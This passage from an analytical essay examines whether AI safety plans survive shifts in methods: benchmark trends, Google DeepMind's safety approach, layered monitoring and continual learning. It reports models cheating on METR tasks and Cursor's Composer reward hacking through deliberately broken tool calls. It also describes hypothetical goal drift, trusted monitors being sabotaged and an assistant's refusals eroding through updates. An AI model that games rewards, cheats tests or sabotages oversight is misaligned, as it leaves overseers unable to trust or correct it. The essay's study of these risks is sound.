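Epoch's index did not exist in early 2024, but we can work out how a forecast based on it would have done. The best score in April 2024 was about 128, and it had been rising by roughly 8 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 145 in June 2026. OpenAI's o3 passed 145 in April 2025, about 14 months earlier. A government that had planned its safety measures around the old trend would have had half as long to prepare as it expected.

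The timing does not prove that reasoning models caused the speed-up. The speed-up dates from April 2024, five months before o1, and Epoch AI says only that the two roughly coincide. Epoch AI also found stronger evidence: the best models without long reasoning improved by just 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the best models overall. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because developers who had reasoning models to work on had less reason to improve the other kind. But it suggests that the smooth trend depends partly on developers changing their methods. If so, anyone who extends the trend is assuming that developers will find another good method when the present one stops producing gains.

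The amount of computation used for reinforcement learning gives a reason to wonder how long the faster trend can last. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer could multiply that by ten and still use much less than pretraining did, but another tenfold increase would take nearly four times as much computation as pretraining. Growth that came from scaling up a small part of the budget should become harder to sustain once that part is large, unless total budgets grow very quickly or developers find something else to scale. The trend line doesn't show this, so a planner has to know something about the method to foresee it.

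The change also weakened the link between computation and capability. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published the figures. Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, while GPT-4.5 scores about 138. The scores still follow a trend over time, but anyone using training computation to identify the more capable model, as some laws do, would have chosen GPT-4.5.

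Changes in method can also make capability harder to measure. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June 2026, it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust, and they are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even on METR's faster trend.

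When METR began measuring time horizons, it could mostly assume that a model that passed a task had actually done it. Training against automatic checks can undermine that assumption by encouraging reward hacking. METR's two figures don't show how much of the cheating came from such training. But if the training is responsible, it made a qualitative difference to METR's measurement.

### What a planner can take from a trend

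Trends are still useful for deciding when to act. Suppose the longest task in a company's safety tests takes a person 16 hours, and its best model has a horizon of one hour. The company's models will reach the longest tasks after four doublings, which take just under a year at METR's faster rate and a little over two years at the slower one. The company can't be sure which rate will hold, but in either case it should start writing longer tests now.

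For some safeguards, a planner may need to know little more than when AI will reach a given capability. A government worried that AI will help people make biological weapons can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The screening works the same way whether the customer's AI system learned biology from pretraining or reinforcement learning, so the objection largely succeeds for measures like this.

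It works much less well for safeguards that act on the AI system itself, because two systems with the same score can need different ones. On Epoch AI's index, o1-mini scores 136.6 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, a difference well within the margins of error. But o1-mini was a small model that reasoned at length before answering, and GPT-4.5 was a very large model that answered directly. Testers had to decide how long to let o1-mini think, and its developer could look for warning signs in its chain of thought. Neither step applied to GPT-4.5 in the same way. Someone who correctly predicted a score of 137 would not have known which kind of system to prepare for.

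A score also doesn't show when in its development a system becomes dangerous. Testing a model just before release makes sense if the danger comes mainly from what the public can do with it, but that is too late if an agent can do damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally. An agent that gathers its own notes may also become dangerous months after passing the test, even though its reported score hasn't changed. Two companies could therefore reach the same point on Epoch's line in the same month and need their most important check at different stages.

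A planner who extrapolated the right trend in the summer of 2025 would have known roughly how capable the best model would be in June 2026, and could have set aside money and staff for that date. But the planner could not have learned from the trend whether to use them for reading the model's reasoning or for restricting what it could access while it worked.

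## The objection that change will be gradual and plans will carry over

Planners who cannot tell what kind of AI is coming may still do well by preparing for the kind that already exists. If methods change gradually, they can adjust their plans along the way, and most of their earlier work will stay useful. Someone who makes this objection can accept that nobody can specify future methods in detail and still deny that plans built on today's methods will fail badly.

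The fullest version of this objection comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), whose *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent AI from severely harming humanity. They plan for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that developers will build powerful systems by 2030. Because that may leave little time, they want an "anytime" plan, made up mostly of safeguards that a developer could quickly add to how it already trains and runs models.

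### What Google DeepMind expects to last

The plan assumes that the *current paradigm* will remain the main way of making AI more capable. Shah and colleagues define this paradigm as one in which developers scale up computation and data, use learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and invent algorithms that do this more efficiently. The definition also includes the tools and scaffolding around a model.

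The assumption would be false if progress within the paradigm stalled, or if a new paradigm replaced it. Shah and colleagues make three claims against a stall and three against a replacement:

1. Past progress came mainly from large increases in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency.
2. These inputs can plausibly keep growing at their recent rates until about 2030.
3. That growth will keep making AI meaningfully more capable.
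4. The current paradigm has a head start in expertise and investment.
5. While it keeps delivering progress, people have less reason to invest in alternatives.
6. No mature alternative shows similar promise.

Estimates suggest that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, while better algorithms for language models halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Together, these give roughly an elevenfold increase in effective computation each year. One study found that a training run in 2030 could feasibly use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's, if somebody were willing to pay for it.

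One reason to doubt that the current paradigm will be replaced is that companies have bought chips and hired staff to suit it, and a new one might make less use of both. Shah and colleagues admit that rising costs could also encourage a switch, since a cheaper paradigm becomes more attractive as the current one gets more expensive.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives another reason to expect continuity. They argue that AI researchers have a history of crowding around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades as a result. Few fields now publish more papers than AI, and the essay cites an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more.

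These are good reasons to think that the paradigm will last, but it is extremely broad. Shah and colleagues' two examples of alternatives outside it are systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of particular people's minds. Prompting, reasoning models and agents all arrived inside the paradigm, and after each one, some plans no longer worked as written. Someone could be right about all six claims and still not know which of a company's safety tests will work in three years.

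Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has limits. If progress stalled, much of their research would matter less, but the danger would also be smaller. If a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would "no longer be appropriate" and they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach. They also accept that a radically different training technique could appear within the current paradigm and behave quite differently as developers scale it up. They think such a technique is unlikely to cause a sudden leap in capability, but they don't rule it out.

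### Smooth scores and broken plans

Google DeepMind's plan also relies on *approximate continuity*, the assumption that general capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as computation, data and research effort increase. The assumption allows for occasional surprises, provided they are not too large, frequent or general. If it holds, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and fix them before models become much more capable.

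The evidence that AI progresses smoothly is quite strong. When thousands of people work on a technology, a breakthrough on one part usually leaves overall progress limited by the other parts. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a larger model went straight from guessing to over 90% on some task. They found only a few, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematics word problems and GPT-4 on a test its designers chose because language models did badly on it. Both jumps followed an increase in training computation of roughly tenfold or more. Averages over many tasks are even steadier. In one study they cite, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computation.

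However, researchers who study scaling often keep the scaffolding fixed to isolate the effect of size. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and say that better scaffolding or post-training might produce larger jumps. This is a serious limitation because experiments with fixed methods can't show how smoothly capability rises when methods change.

They describe one case that would worry them. Someone outside the company discovers a new way of prompting or scaffolding a model that is already on sale, and it works for anyone with ordinary access. Users then gain abilities that no safety test covered. A rule requiring tests only before release would not require new ones, since the developer released the model months ago.

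Even when scores rise smoothly, people can disagree about whether a change was gradual. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned board and video games by reinforcement learning and searched ahead before each move. Within a few years, much of the excitement had shifted to language models such as GPT-3, which learned by predicting text. Safety researchers still argue over whether this shift was continuous.

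Some people point out that MuZero and language models both use machine learning, that many safety techniques would work on either, and that the switch from one to the other caused no great break in benchmark trends. They add that a weak version of any new kind of system will come before a strong one, so there should be some warning. Others reply that making MuZero safe is a very different problem from making a language model safe. Even the first group concedes that nobody turned MuZero into a language model step by step. Language models proved far more useful for most of what people wanted.

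Much of this disagreement goes away if we ask which plans survived. A safety team planning for MuZero in 2019 could have learned what the system was training to do by checking its reward, which for a board game is just winning or losing. GPT-3's pretraining had no such reward to check. A rule that testers must keep an untested system off the internet would have worked equally well for both. So the first plan could not carry over, even though the change was smooth on the benchmarks. Google DeepMind's definition doesn't capture this difference, because it counts language models and game-playing systems with search as examples of the same paradigm.

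A weak version can also come first without giving much warning. Early experiments with long reasoning were a weak version of reasoning models, but their results were disappointing.

### Why plan around present methods at all

Safety researchers were defending this kind of planning long before Google DeepMind's paper. In 2016 some of them began using the term *prosaic AI* for the possibility that people would build human-level AI without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. A chance of more than 10% was enough for their argument. If existing methods might be sufficient, researchers could already study the systems they would have to make safe, and had little excuse for waiting.

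They also had a neat argument about the cost of guessing wrong. Suppose a safety method depends entirely on some design choice that developers have yet to make, and the most likely option has probability $p$. A team that works only on that option has a chance $p$ of doing useful work. If it knew the choice in advance, all its work would be useful. The knowledge would therefore make the team at most

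$$\frac{1}{p}$$

times as productive. With four equally likely designs, that is a factor of four, which hardly justifies waiting ten years to find out. But the calculation needs a list of designs with probabilities attached. If the eventual design is not on anybody's list, as with MacIntyre's wheel, then $p$ tells the team nothing about it.

*Nearcasting*, a term from 2022, is a more deliberate version of the same habit. A nearcaster asks what people should do if extremely powerful AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. The answers are concrete, and they matter most if such AI arrives soon, when methods will have changed least and people will have the least time to react. Nearcasters can also repeat the exercise every few years and learn from how their answers change.

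The original nearcast borrowed Cotra's picture of training, which heavily emphasized human feedback. Advice that depended on human judges would therefore have lost some of its value within three years, while advice about keeping a dangerous model secure would have lost very little. Nearcasting seems a sound way to begin a plan, provided someone repeats it.

### Which safety work survives a change

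Plans built around present methods can become obsolete when the methods change, as happened in city transport. In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 horses, and their manure was a growing threat to public health. People responded sensibly by organising street cleaning and building factories to process dead horses. Then cars and electric trams replaced the horses, and the manure problem disappeared. Cars brought exhaust fumes, which earlier work on manure had not prepared people to handle. Collisions with pedestrians continued, but airbags and traffic lights drew little on methods for controlling frightened horses.

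AI safety work may not carry over, either because the problem it addresses vanishes or because the problem remains but needs a different solution. To see how much of it would carry over, suppose the first really dangerous AI is not a language model. Perhaps it learns to act in the world before it learns much about the world, reversing the usual order of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Many tests would still run on a new kind of system, because testers can give any system a task and watch what it does, and the software that manages such tests barely depends on what is inside the system. Researchers can also train a language model to have a hidden goal and see whether another team can discover it, and they could repeat this experiment with almost any system they know how to train. Some tools for examining a model's internal activity might also work, because a system with broad knowledge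 probably needs only a little of that knowledge at any moment. But methods that read the chain of thought would fail if the new system did not reason in words.

A test may still run after it has stopped measuring what it was designed to measure. A set of questions that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about how another kind of system behaves. Researchers would have to validate the test again before trusting it, and a company in a hurry could easily skip that step because the software would still produce a score.

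Language models could also help with safety work on their successors, even if none of the research about them applied directly. Developers could use trusted models to watch a new system and flag suspicious actions. Shah and colleagues propose monitoring in layers, where automatic filters that use little compute check everything, reasoning models examine the doubtful cases, and people audit some of the rest. This helps only if the older models are trustworthy, because a model with goals of its own might sabotage the work.

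The most general parts of Google DeepMind's plan seem to carry over best. For chatbots, reasoning models and agents alike, the plan is to use AI to help people judge what an AI system is doing, then extend that oversight to everything the system does. But the details change, and Shah and colleagues say that developers of agents need to put much more effort into controlling access to tools than developers of chatbots do.

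Shah and colleagues also identify a change that would weaken their defence against misuse. They assume that dangerous capabilities will appear in advanced models from a few central developers, who can add safeguards and restrict access. Citing Drexler, they consider a future in which the danger comes from several components working together, each of which is easy to copy. Safeguarding one component would then achieve little, because a criminal could rebuild it without the safeguard.

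The record since 2018 partly supports both sides. Developers still train models by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce error, and still store what a model learns in a large set of parameters. Safety research that relied on either of these remains relevant. The assumption that training ends before deployment begins has held up less well.

### A risk that Google DeepMind put off

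Shah and colleagues plan for risks from foreseeable improvements and defer more speculative ones until there is better evidence. They argue that safeguards are much easier to design once people know how a capability will arise, and that premature ones may turn out to be unnecessary or even harmful. Approximate continuity makes this reasonable, because it lets them expect to see a deferred risk coming before it does any damage.

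One of the deferred risks is *goal drift*. Imagine that a bank tells an agent to act in its customers' interests. While reasoning about a long task, the agent develops a new way of thinking about people and companies, in which "customer" no longer refers to a clear group. The agent then has to reinterpret its instructions, and nobody has tested its new interpretation. Its earlier training may not keep it safe once its concepts have changed.

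Shah and colleagues thought in April 2025 that reasoning at inference was much too weak to cause this. They noted Cotra's earlier judgement that AI would lag far behind people for a long time at *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn, which includes picking up new skills from context. They cited ARC-AGI, which tests the same skill with puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. They also argued that designing current models so that pretraining can run in parallel reduces their ability to reason through long sequences of dependent steps.

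In the original ARC-AGI, a model sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. A model that does well has learned an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence. High scores therefore undermine one of the reasons for deferring the problem of goal drift, but they don't show that goals have begun to drift. The model needs each rule for only one puzzle, and solving the puzzle doesn't require it to rethink its other concepts or reinterpret a long-term goal. Scores can also depend on how much computation the model uses, its scaffolding, and whether its developer trained it on similar puzzles.

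Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason for caution about such tests. They say that language models can already learn from a few examples in their context, but only for a limited set of tasks, and that there may be no single breakthrough that lets AI learn this efficiently on every task. When a model masters a benchmark, researchers often find that the benchmark measured less than they had hoped. A rise in ARC-AGI scores is therefore more useful as a signal to look for goal drift than as a measurement of it. Researchers could then test for drift directly, for example by giving an agent a long task that forces it to revise its concepts and checking how it then interprets its instructions.

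The failures that OpenAI's staff met in 2026 with a long-running model seem to have come from the model's persistence, so they are not evidence of goal drift. OpenAI caught them in time to pause, which is how things should go if approximate continuity is right. But they also bear on the deferral policy, because the warning came from the failures themselves. For a risk that could cause severe harm, a developer would want an earlier warning, and Shah and colleagues reject waiting for harm as a way of handling such risks. They name meta-learning as the skill to watch when assessing goal drift, but they don't say how good at it a model must become before somebody starts work on the safeguards.

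### Slow customers and fast laboratories

Even if methods change suddenly, society may have plenty of time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and people's adoption of those products. They allow that methods could improve suddenly, but they expect the economic effects to take decades because people and organisations change slowly.

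Their examples are mostly persuasive. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance claims, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factories benefited fully only when their owners redesigned them around production lines.

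The slow pace of adoption is a strong answer to the fear that a new training method will transform every hospital within a year. It gives a health regulator time that no forecast of AI methods could provide. The regulator can watch hospitals test a product and require more evidence before they rely on it.

Slow adoption gives much less time to people overseeing the AI companies themselves. These companies can change how they train their models, or try out a new kind of agent internally as OpenAI did, without waiting for customers. They also face fewer obstacles to adoption than hospitals do, since much of their work is programming and the people who build the tools sit near the people who use them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in methods matters less. That is probably true of most harms, but an agent that damages computer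 systems during training or internal use is an exception.

Some changes in how the public uses AI happen quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", which behaved bizarrely in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to show how hard it is to foresee every condition a product will meet. It also shows that a test designed for short conversations can become inadequate as soon as people have longer ones, without any organisation having to restructure.

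### When AI speeds up the research

The time available for adapting a plan could shrink further if AI systems take over more of AI research. Approximate continuity does not prevent this, because it describes how capability responds to computation, data and research effort, and does not limit progress per month. If automated researchers multiply research effort tenfold, ten years' worth of gradual progress could happen in about one.

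Shah and colleagues use an economic model to ask whether such a process would feed on itself. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software and $I$ the effort that goes into improving it. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta A^{-\beta}I^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and $\theta$ is a constant. The number $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, and $\beta$ measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, $c$. More efficient software means more research from the same chips, so $I=cA$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling of efficiency then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. If the ratio $r=\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1, the doublings get faster.

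One study estimated $r$ at 0.83 for computer chess, the area with the best data, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other areas of software the median estimates were above 1, but the data were too weak to confirm this. If $\lambda=1$ and the first doubling takes 12 months, then with $r=0.83$ the next two take about 14 and 16 months. With an illustrative $r=1.5$, the next three take about 9.5, 7.6 and 6 months. A regulator that reviews its rules every three years would see two complete doublings before its first review in the slower case, and four in the faster one.

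The model is very simple. It leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments, which makes it too optimistic about speed, and the new chips that companies would keep buying, which makes it too pessimistic. Efficiency can also double without a qualitative change in practice. But if automated researchers can try many more methods in a year, the successful ones should arrive closer together. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that automated research will take off at a single moment. They expect automation to increase gradually, with hardware and costs continuing to limit new methods.

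Shah and colleagues would respond by using AI to speed up safety research as well. In the near term, they expect safety and capability research to accelerate at roughly similar rates, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. They find the longer term hard to predict, but they believe AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work of keeping AI safe.

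At that point, the claim that plans will carry over depends on whether AI systems can revise the plans as fast as they change how AI is trained and deployed, and whether people can tell a good revision from a bad one. Some safety researchers think people could hand the work over to an AI system after examining its judgement and honesty, without checking that each piece of its research will apply to the next kind of system. Others fear research that convinces a human reviewer but fails when the methods change again. Review could also be slow. A reviewer who needs two months to check a safety argument can check only six a year, however quickly AI systems write them. Shah and colleagues call the handover a period of elevated risk and want more efficient ways for people to verify AI systems' safety research.

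## Continual learning, a change that is expected but not specified

Many researchers expect AI systems to keep learning after release, but they disagree about how the systems will do it. A planner today can anticipate the general kind of change but not the specific method, much like someone who believed Kokotajlo's essay in 2021. Because nobody knows yet how continual learning will turn out, hindsight can't make these forecasts look better than they are.

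The usual order of training, testing and release depends on developers freezing the model before they test it, according to *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. If the model kept changing, a test in May might tell you little about the system people use in June.

### Three places to keep what a system learns

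Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the system keeps what it has learned:

1. *In context.* The system learns from earlier turns of a conversation and loses this when the session ends.
2. *In storage.* The system writes to an external store, such as a file of notes, and reads it in later sessions.
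3. *In parameters.* Experience after release changes the system itself, usually the model's *weights*, which is another word for its parameters.

In Qiu's notation, learning in context or in storage changes the context $c$, while learning in the weights changes the parameters $\theta$.

Chatbots and agents learn in context, and many, including ChatGPT and Claude, now also have stored memory. Mem0, which sells memory software for agents, reported that calls to its service rose from 35 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 186 million in the third (The Tech Portal, *Mem0 raises $24Mn to build memory layer for forgetful AI agents*, 2025).

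Changing the weights after release is much rarer, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it as still under research. The coding company Cursor comes closest to doing it at scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using its model Composer, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026.

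The startup Trajectory wants to do something similar outside programming. It retrains freely available models on feedback from each client's users. Its clients include the legal AI company Harvey, according to UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round*. Progress may be slower outside programming because success is harder to measure (Infobae, *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google*, 2026).

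Whether Cursor's method counts as continual learning is debatable. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions released by a provider, to reserve the term for systems that adapt continuously and by themselves. Cursor does release versions, but at a rate of one every five hours, it could release 144 in a 30-day month. An outside evaluator who took two weeks to test one version might report on a model that was 67 versions out of date.

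### Why new learning can erase old learning

By 1989, psychologists had found that neural networks can lose old skills when trained on new examples, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because the same weights serve many skills, and training adjusts them to fit the new examples with no check on how this affects the old skills.

Suppose a toy model has one weight, $w$, and its error is $(w-1)^2$ on an old task and $(w-3)^2$ on a new one. Training on the old task sets $w$ to 1. Training next on the new task alone moves $w$ to 3 and raises the error on the old task from 0 to 4. If the developer instead trains on equal amounts of old and new examples, $w$ settles at 2, with an error of 1 on each task.

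If the model also has a second weight, $v$, that only the new task uses, the new error becomes $(w+v-3)^2$. Training on the new task from $w=1$ and $v=0$ moves both weights by the same amount, to $w=2$ and $v=1$. The old error is then only 1. If the developer freezes $w$ and trains only $v$, the model reaches $w=1$ and $v=2$ and does both tasks perfectly. Mixing in old examples gives the same result.

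In her 2026 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, AI researcher Stephanie Chan says that forgetting is less of a problem than it used to be because large models have more room for new skills, and developers can replay old data or train a small set of added weights. But real skills overlap far more than the two in the toy model, and Chan notes that added weights usually handle a single round of learning, not successive rounds.

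Narrow industrial systems can already learn continually. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used data from the engineering company Bosch on 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Storing all the old sensor data and retraining from scratch was often impractical. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning. A company can recheck such a system on every configuration after each update, but a general assistant can't be checked this way because there is no complete list of its tasks.

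Forgetting matters for safety because, as Oxford AIGI warns, the weights responsible for safe behaviour, such as refusals, are not separate from those responsible for skills. Ordinary fine-tuning can already weaken a model's safety training, even when the data is harmless and commonly used, according to a finding Chan cites.

### An office assistant after a month

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that drafts and sends email. Before release, testers make 200 improper requests, such as asking it to send payroll records to a stranger, and the assistant refuses 198 of them. The testers also check a separate program that blocks payroll files from leaving the company unless the recipient is on an approved list, which only the security team can edit.

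If the assistant learns only in context, an employee who likes short emails has to tell it so every morning. The assistant may also become easier to persuade during a long argument, since Pacchiardi and colleagues report that refusals can already weaken this way. But every new session starts with the system that the testers examined, so the score of 198 still applies to new sessions a month later. Before release, the testers could also have measured what happens in long sessions.

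Suppose the assistant now keeps notes that all the staff share. Maria, who runs payroll, tells it to stop questioning her when she sends records to the company's accountant. It writes down that payroll records may go to outside accountants without checks, which is broader than what she said. Three weeks later, it tries to send the records to a fraudster who claims to be an accountant. The testers sent their 200 requests to an assistant without notes, which the company no longer uses. But the company can repeat the test with the notes loaded, and it can find and delete the bad sentence.

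Finally, suppose the developer adjusts the weights every night to favour responses that users accept. People who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so the assistant learns to refuse less. Oxford AIGI describes the same process, without any attacker, in an imaginary coding assistant. If each update makes a refusal half a percent less likely, the assistant will on average refuse 197 of the 200 requests after one night, 188 after ten nights and 170 after thirty. Because the change is in the weights, the developer can't undo it by deleting a sentence. A tester who compared each version only with the previous night's would probably dismiss the difference as chance, but a comparison with the released version would show a clear decline within about ten days.

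| Result before release | Learns in context | Learns in notes | Learns in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant refused 198 of 200 improper requests | Still applies to new sessions | Applies only without the notes | No longer applies |
| Separate program blocked payroll files to unapproved addresses | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies |

The test of the separate program stays valid because the program doesn't learn. The program would have stopped the fraudster whatever the assistant's notes said. But it only checks files, so an assistant that learned to paste records into the body of an email would get around it.

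### Predicted consequences

Chan argues that much of today's work on evaluation and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) assumes a fixed model. Developers publish test results for the version they release, and the reinforcement learning that shapes its behaviour is too expensive to repeat for every update. She imagines each of the 500 largest American companies updating its own model every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day. Frequent testing could also backfire, because a model that learns from its tests may become good at passing them without becoming safer.

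How a system learns after release could also affect what it tries to achieve. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, Rohan Subramani and others describe three ways an agent's goals could change (third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*).

The simplest way continual learning could change an agent's goals is that the agent learns from its job. Developers choose training tasks carefully, but a workplace rewards whatever gets the work done. An agent could change in response, much as some people become less honest about their hours because they bill by the hour. An agent might also reflect on conflicting instructions, settle on a simpler principle and save it. Before agents had memory, such a principle disappeared when the session ended. If many copies of an agent share a memory, one copy's changed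 goals could spread to the rest.

There is already some evidence that learning during deployment can teach a model unintended behavior. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer tried to use a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a bad reward by making a broken tool call when it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. These were cases of reward hacking and don't show that Composer's goals changed in any deeper sense. The evidence for the other two routes is much weaker.

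The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the broadest set of predictions, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). Two of the eight are about safety. He expects checks between training and deployment to lose their meaning if the model changes every day, so he concludes that governments should not lock in safety rules now. He also expects alignment methods to need a complete overhaul, partly because a malicious user could plant something harmful in a model that learns from everyone.

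His other predictions are mostly about business and competition. AI systems will become more varied as they learn from different experiences. The company with the best model will attract more use, learn more from it and extend its lead, so companies will want to release their best models sooner. Customers will find it harder to switch, because a new model would lack months of experience with their work. They will try to avoid this dependence. AI companies, meanwhile, will offer discounts to customers who share their data, or refuse their best models to those who don't. Because private weights are expensive to run, large organisations will benefit more than individuals.

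These forecasts disagree in ways that matter to planners. Patel notes that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it, and thinks such a delay would become costly. The LessWrong post calls it plausible that companies would keep the agents that learn most freely mostly internal and release tested snapshots. Planners should worry most about what happens among the public if Patel is right, and about what happens inside the companies if the post is. Patel's forecast of varied AI minds also depends on systems learning separately, whereas the spread of goals between copies depends on their sharing what they learn.

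Some effects could be good. According to the LessWrong post, notes in plain language would give monitors more to read, and developers could correct bad behaviour soon after it appeared. An agent that remembered its past actions could also explain them better, if it were honest.

### Will the weights change at all?

Stored notes may turn out to be enough. Patel thinks they won't be, and asks us to imagine a series of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries to play, writes notes for the next and leaves. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first try.

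The analogy works for skills that people can't put into words. But a language model starts a new job with a lot of relevant practice from its training, so it may be closer to an experienced saxophonist reading notes about a new band. The LessWrong authors find it plausible that readable, limited updates could be enough for most white-collar jobs. They think the hardest research might require changing the weights, because a model may not be able to learn an entirely new field from text in its context.

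A small experiment supports combining further training with database lookup. According to a November 2026 report in Inc. Russia, researchers at Georgia Tech invented events for 2030 to 2035 and trained models on them with a method called Synapse. Accuracy on questions about these events was about 14 percentage points higher than with existing methods. However, the updated models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as the wind speed of an invented hurricane, and looking up such figures in a database worked better.

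Cost is another reason to doubt that everyone will have a model with its own changing weights. A chip has to read the weights from memory to generate text, and when thousands of people use the same weights, it can read them once for everyone. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 responses at once. Someone running private weights alone might get less than a hundredth of the work from the same computing power. A large company could have enough requests to run its own version efficiently. Individual models would also be less expensive if the personal part fit into a small set of added weights, which is one reason cost doesn't rule them out.

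Developers may also keep releasing separate versions. In late November 2026, the blogger thezvi's *AI #196* still covered numbered releases, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and a document on their safety. Even Cursor names its larger updates, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes the move from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5.

Separate releases would keep the familiar order of training, testing and release, but shorter intervals between them could leave no time to use the test results. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. In *AI #192*, thezvi wrote that this largely invalidated his review of Argon's safety documents.

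### How much can planners foresee now?

Of the five questions of foresight, the forecasts do best on whether practice will change. Almost everyone who writes about continual learning expects more of it, and stored memory is already in use. They also agree on the family of change, if it is defined as any lasting update after release. That definition is very broad, covering both a text file that anyone can edit and a nightly change to billions of weights.

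Forecasts do much worse on how continual learning will be achieved than on whether it will be. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* lists five things that could change after release: the weights, the context, the memory, the scaffolding and the tools. Its authors say they are not confident about which methods are most promising.

In November 2026 researchers described another possibility, in which a model edits weights directly instead of training. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a mathematics test about sixfold in this way. Two weeks later, a different team claimed that a model with 27 billion weights had edited its own. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best result was a rise from 57.2% to 63.8% on mathematics problems. Three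 smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves, and nobody had independently repeated the work. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build up. The method may not prove useful, but a rule that defined continual learning as further *training* would not cover it.

Nobody has a reliable date either. In January 2026 Oxford AIGI considered continual learning at scale in the most advanced models "pretty far by AI timelines". Two months later, Cursor described its five-hour cycle for Composer. The forecast may still hold, because Composer is a specialised model and people check each version, but the date depends a lot on what counts as continual learning.

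Forecasts of the consequences of continual learning are unusually detailed, and several people have explained how particular tests would stop working. In this respect, planners are better placed than they were before reasoning models appeared. But most of the predicted harms have not been tested, and people disagree widely about who will release what, and to whom.

### Preparing without the recipe

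Under any of the possible recipes, the system people use may differ from the one testers examined, and a planner can still prepare for that. Oxford AIGI suggests *drift bounds*, which limit how far a system may move from its tested state before someone has to test it again. The rule might require a new review of the office assistant if the assistant refuses fewer than 190 of the 200 requests. This works whether the change comes from a note, a nightly update or a direct edit to the weights. It also avoids the mistake of comparing each version only with the previous one. Testers would need to change the requests regularly so that the assistant couldn't simply learn those 200.

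Developers can also keep the released version and a log of later updates, so they can find and undo a bad change. Where notes and weight updates work about equally well, notes are safer because people can read and delete them. Separately controlling what the assistant can access, such as the email program, is useful however it learns.

Pacchiardi and colleagues want testers to start practising on today's systems, some of which already learn in context or by keeping notes. They propose simulated workplaces in which a system interacts with artificial users over many sessions. Testers would regularly pause its learning to measure what it can do and how it tends to behave, and could then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed system will change.

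Such simulations could miss rare problems. Suppose one user history in a thousand leads an assistant into harmful behaviour that it doesn't later abandon. A developer who simulated 500 histories would have about a 61% chance of seeing no such case, but a million users would produce about 1,000.

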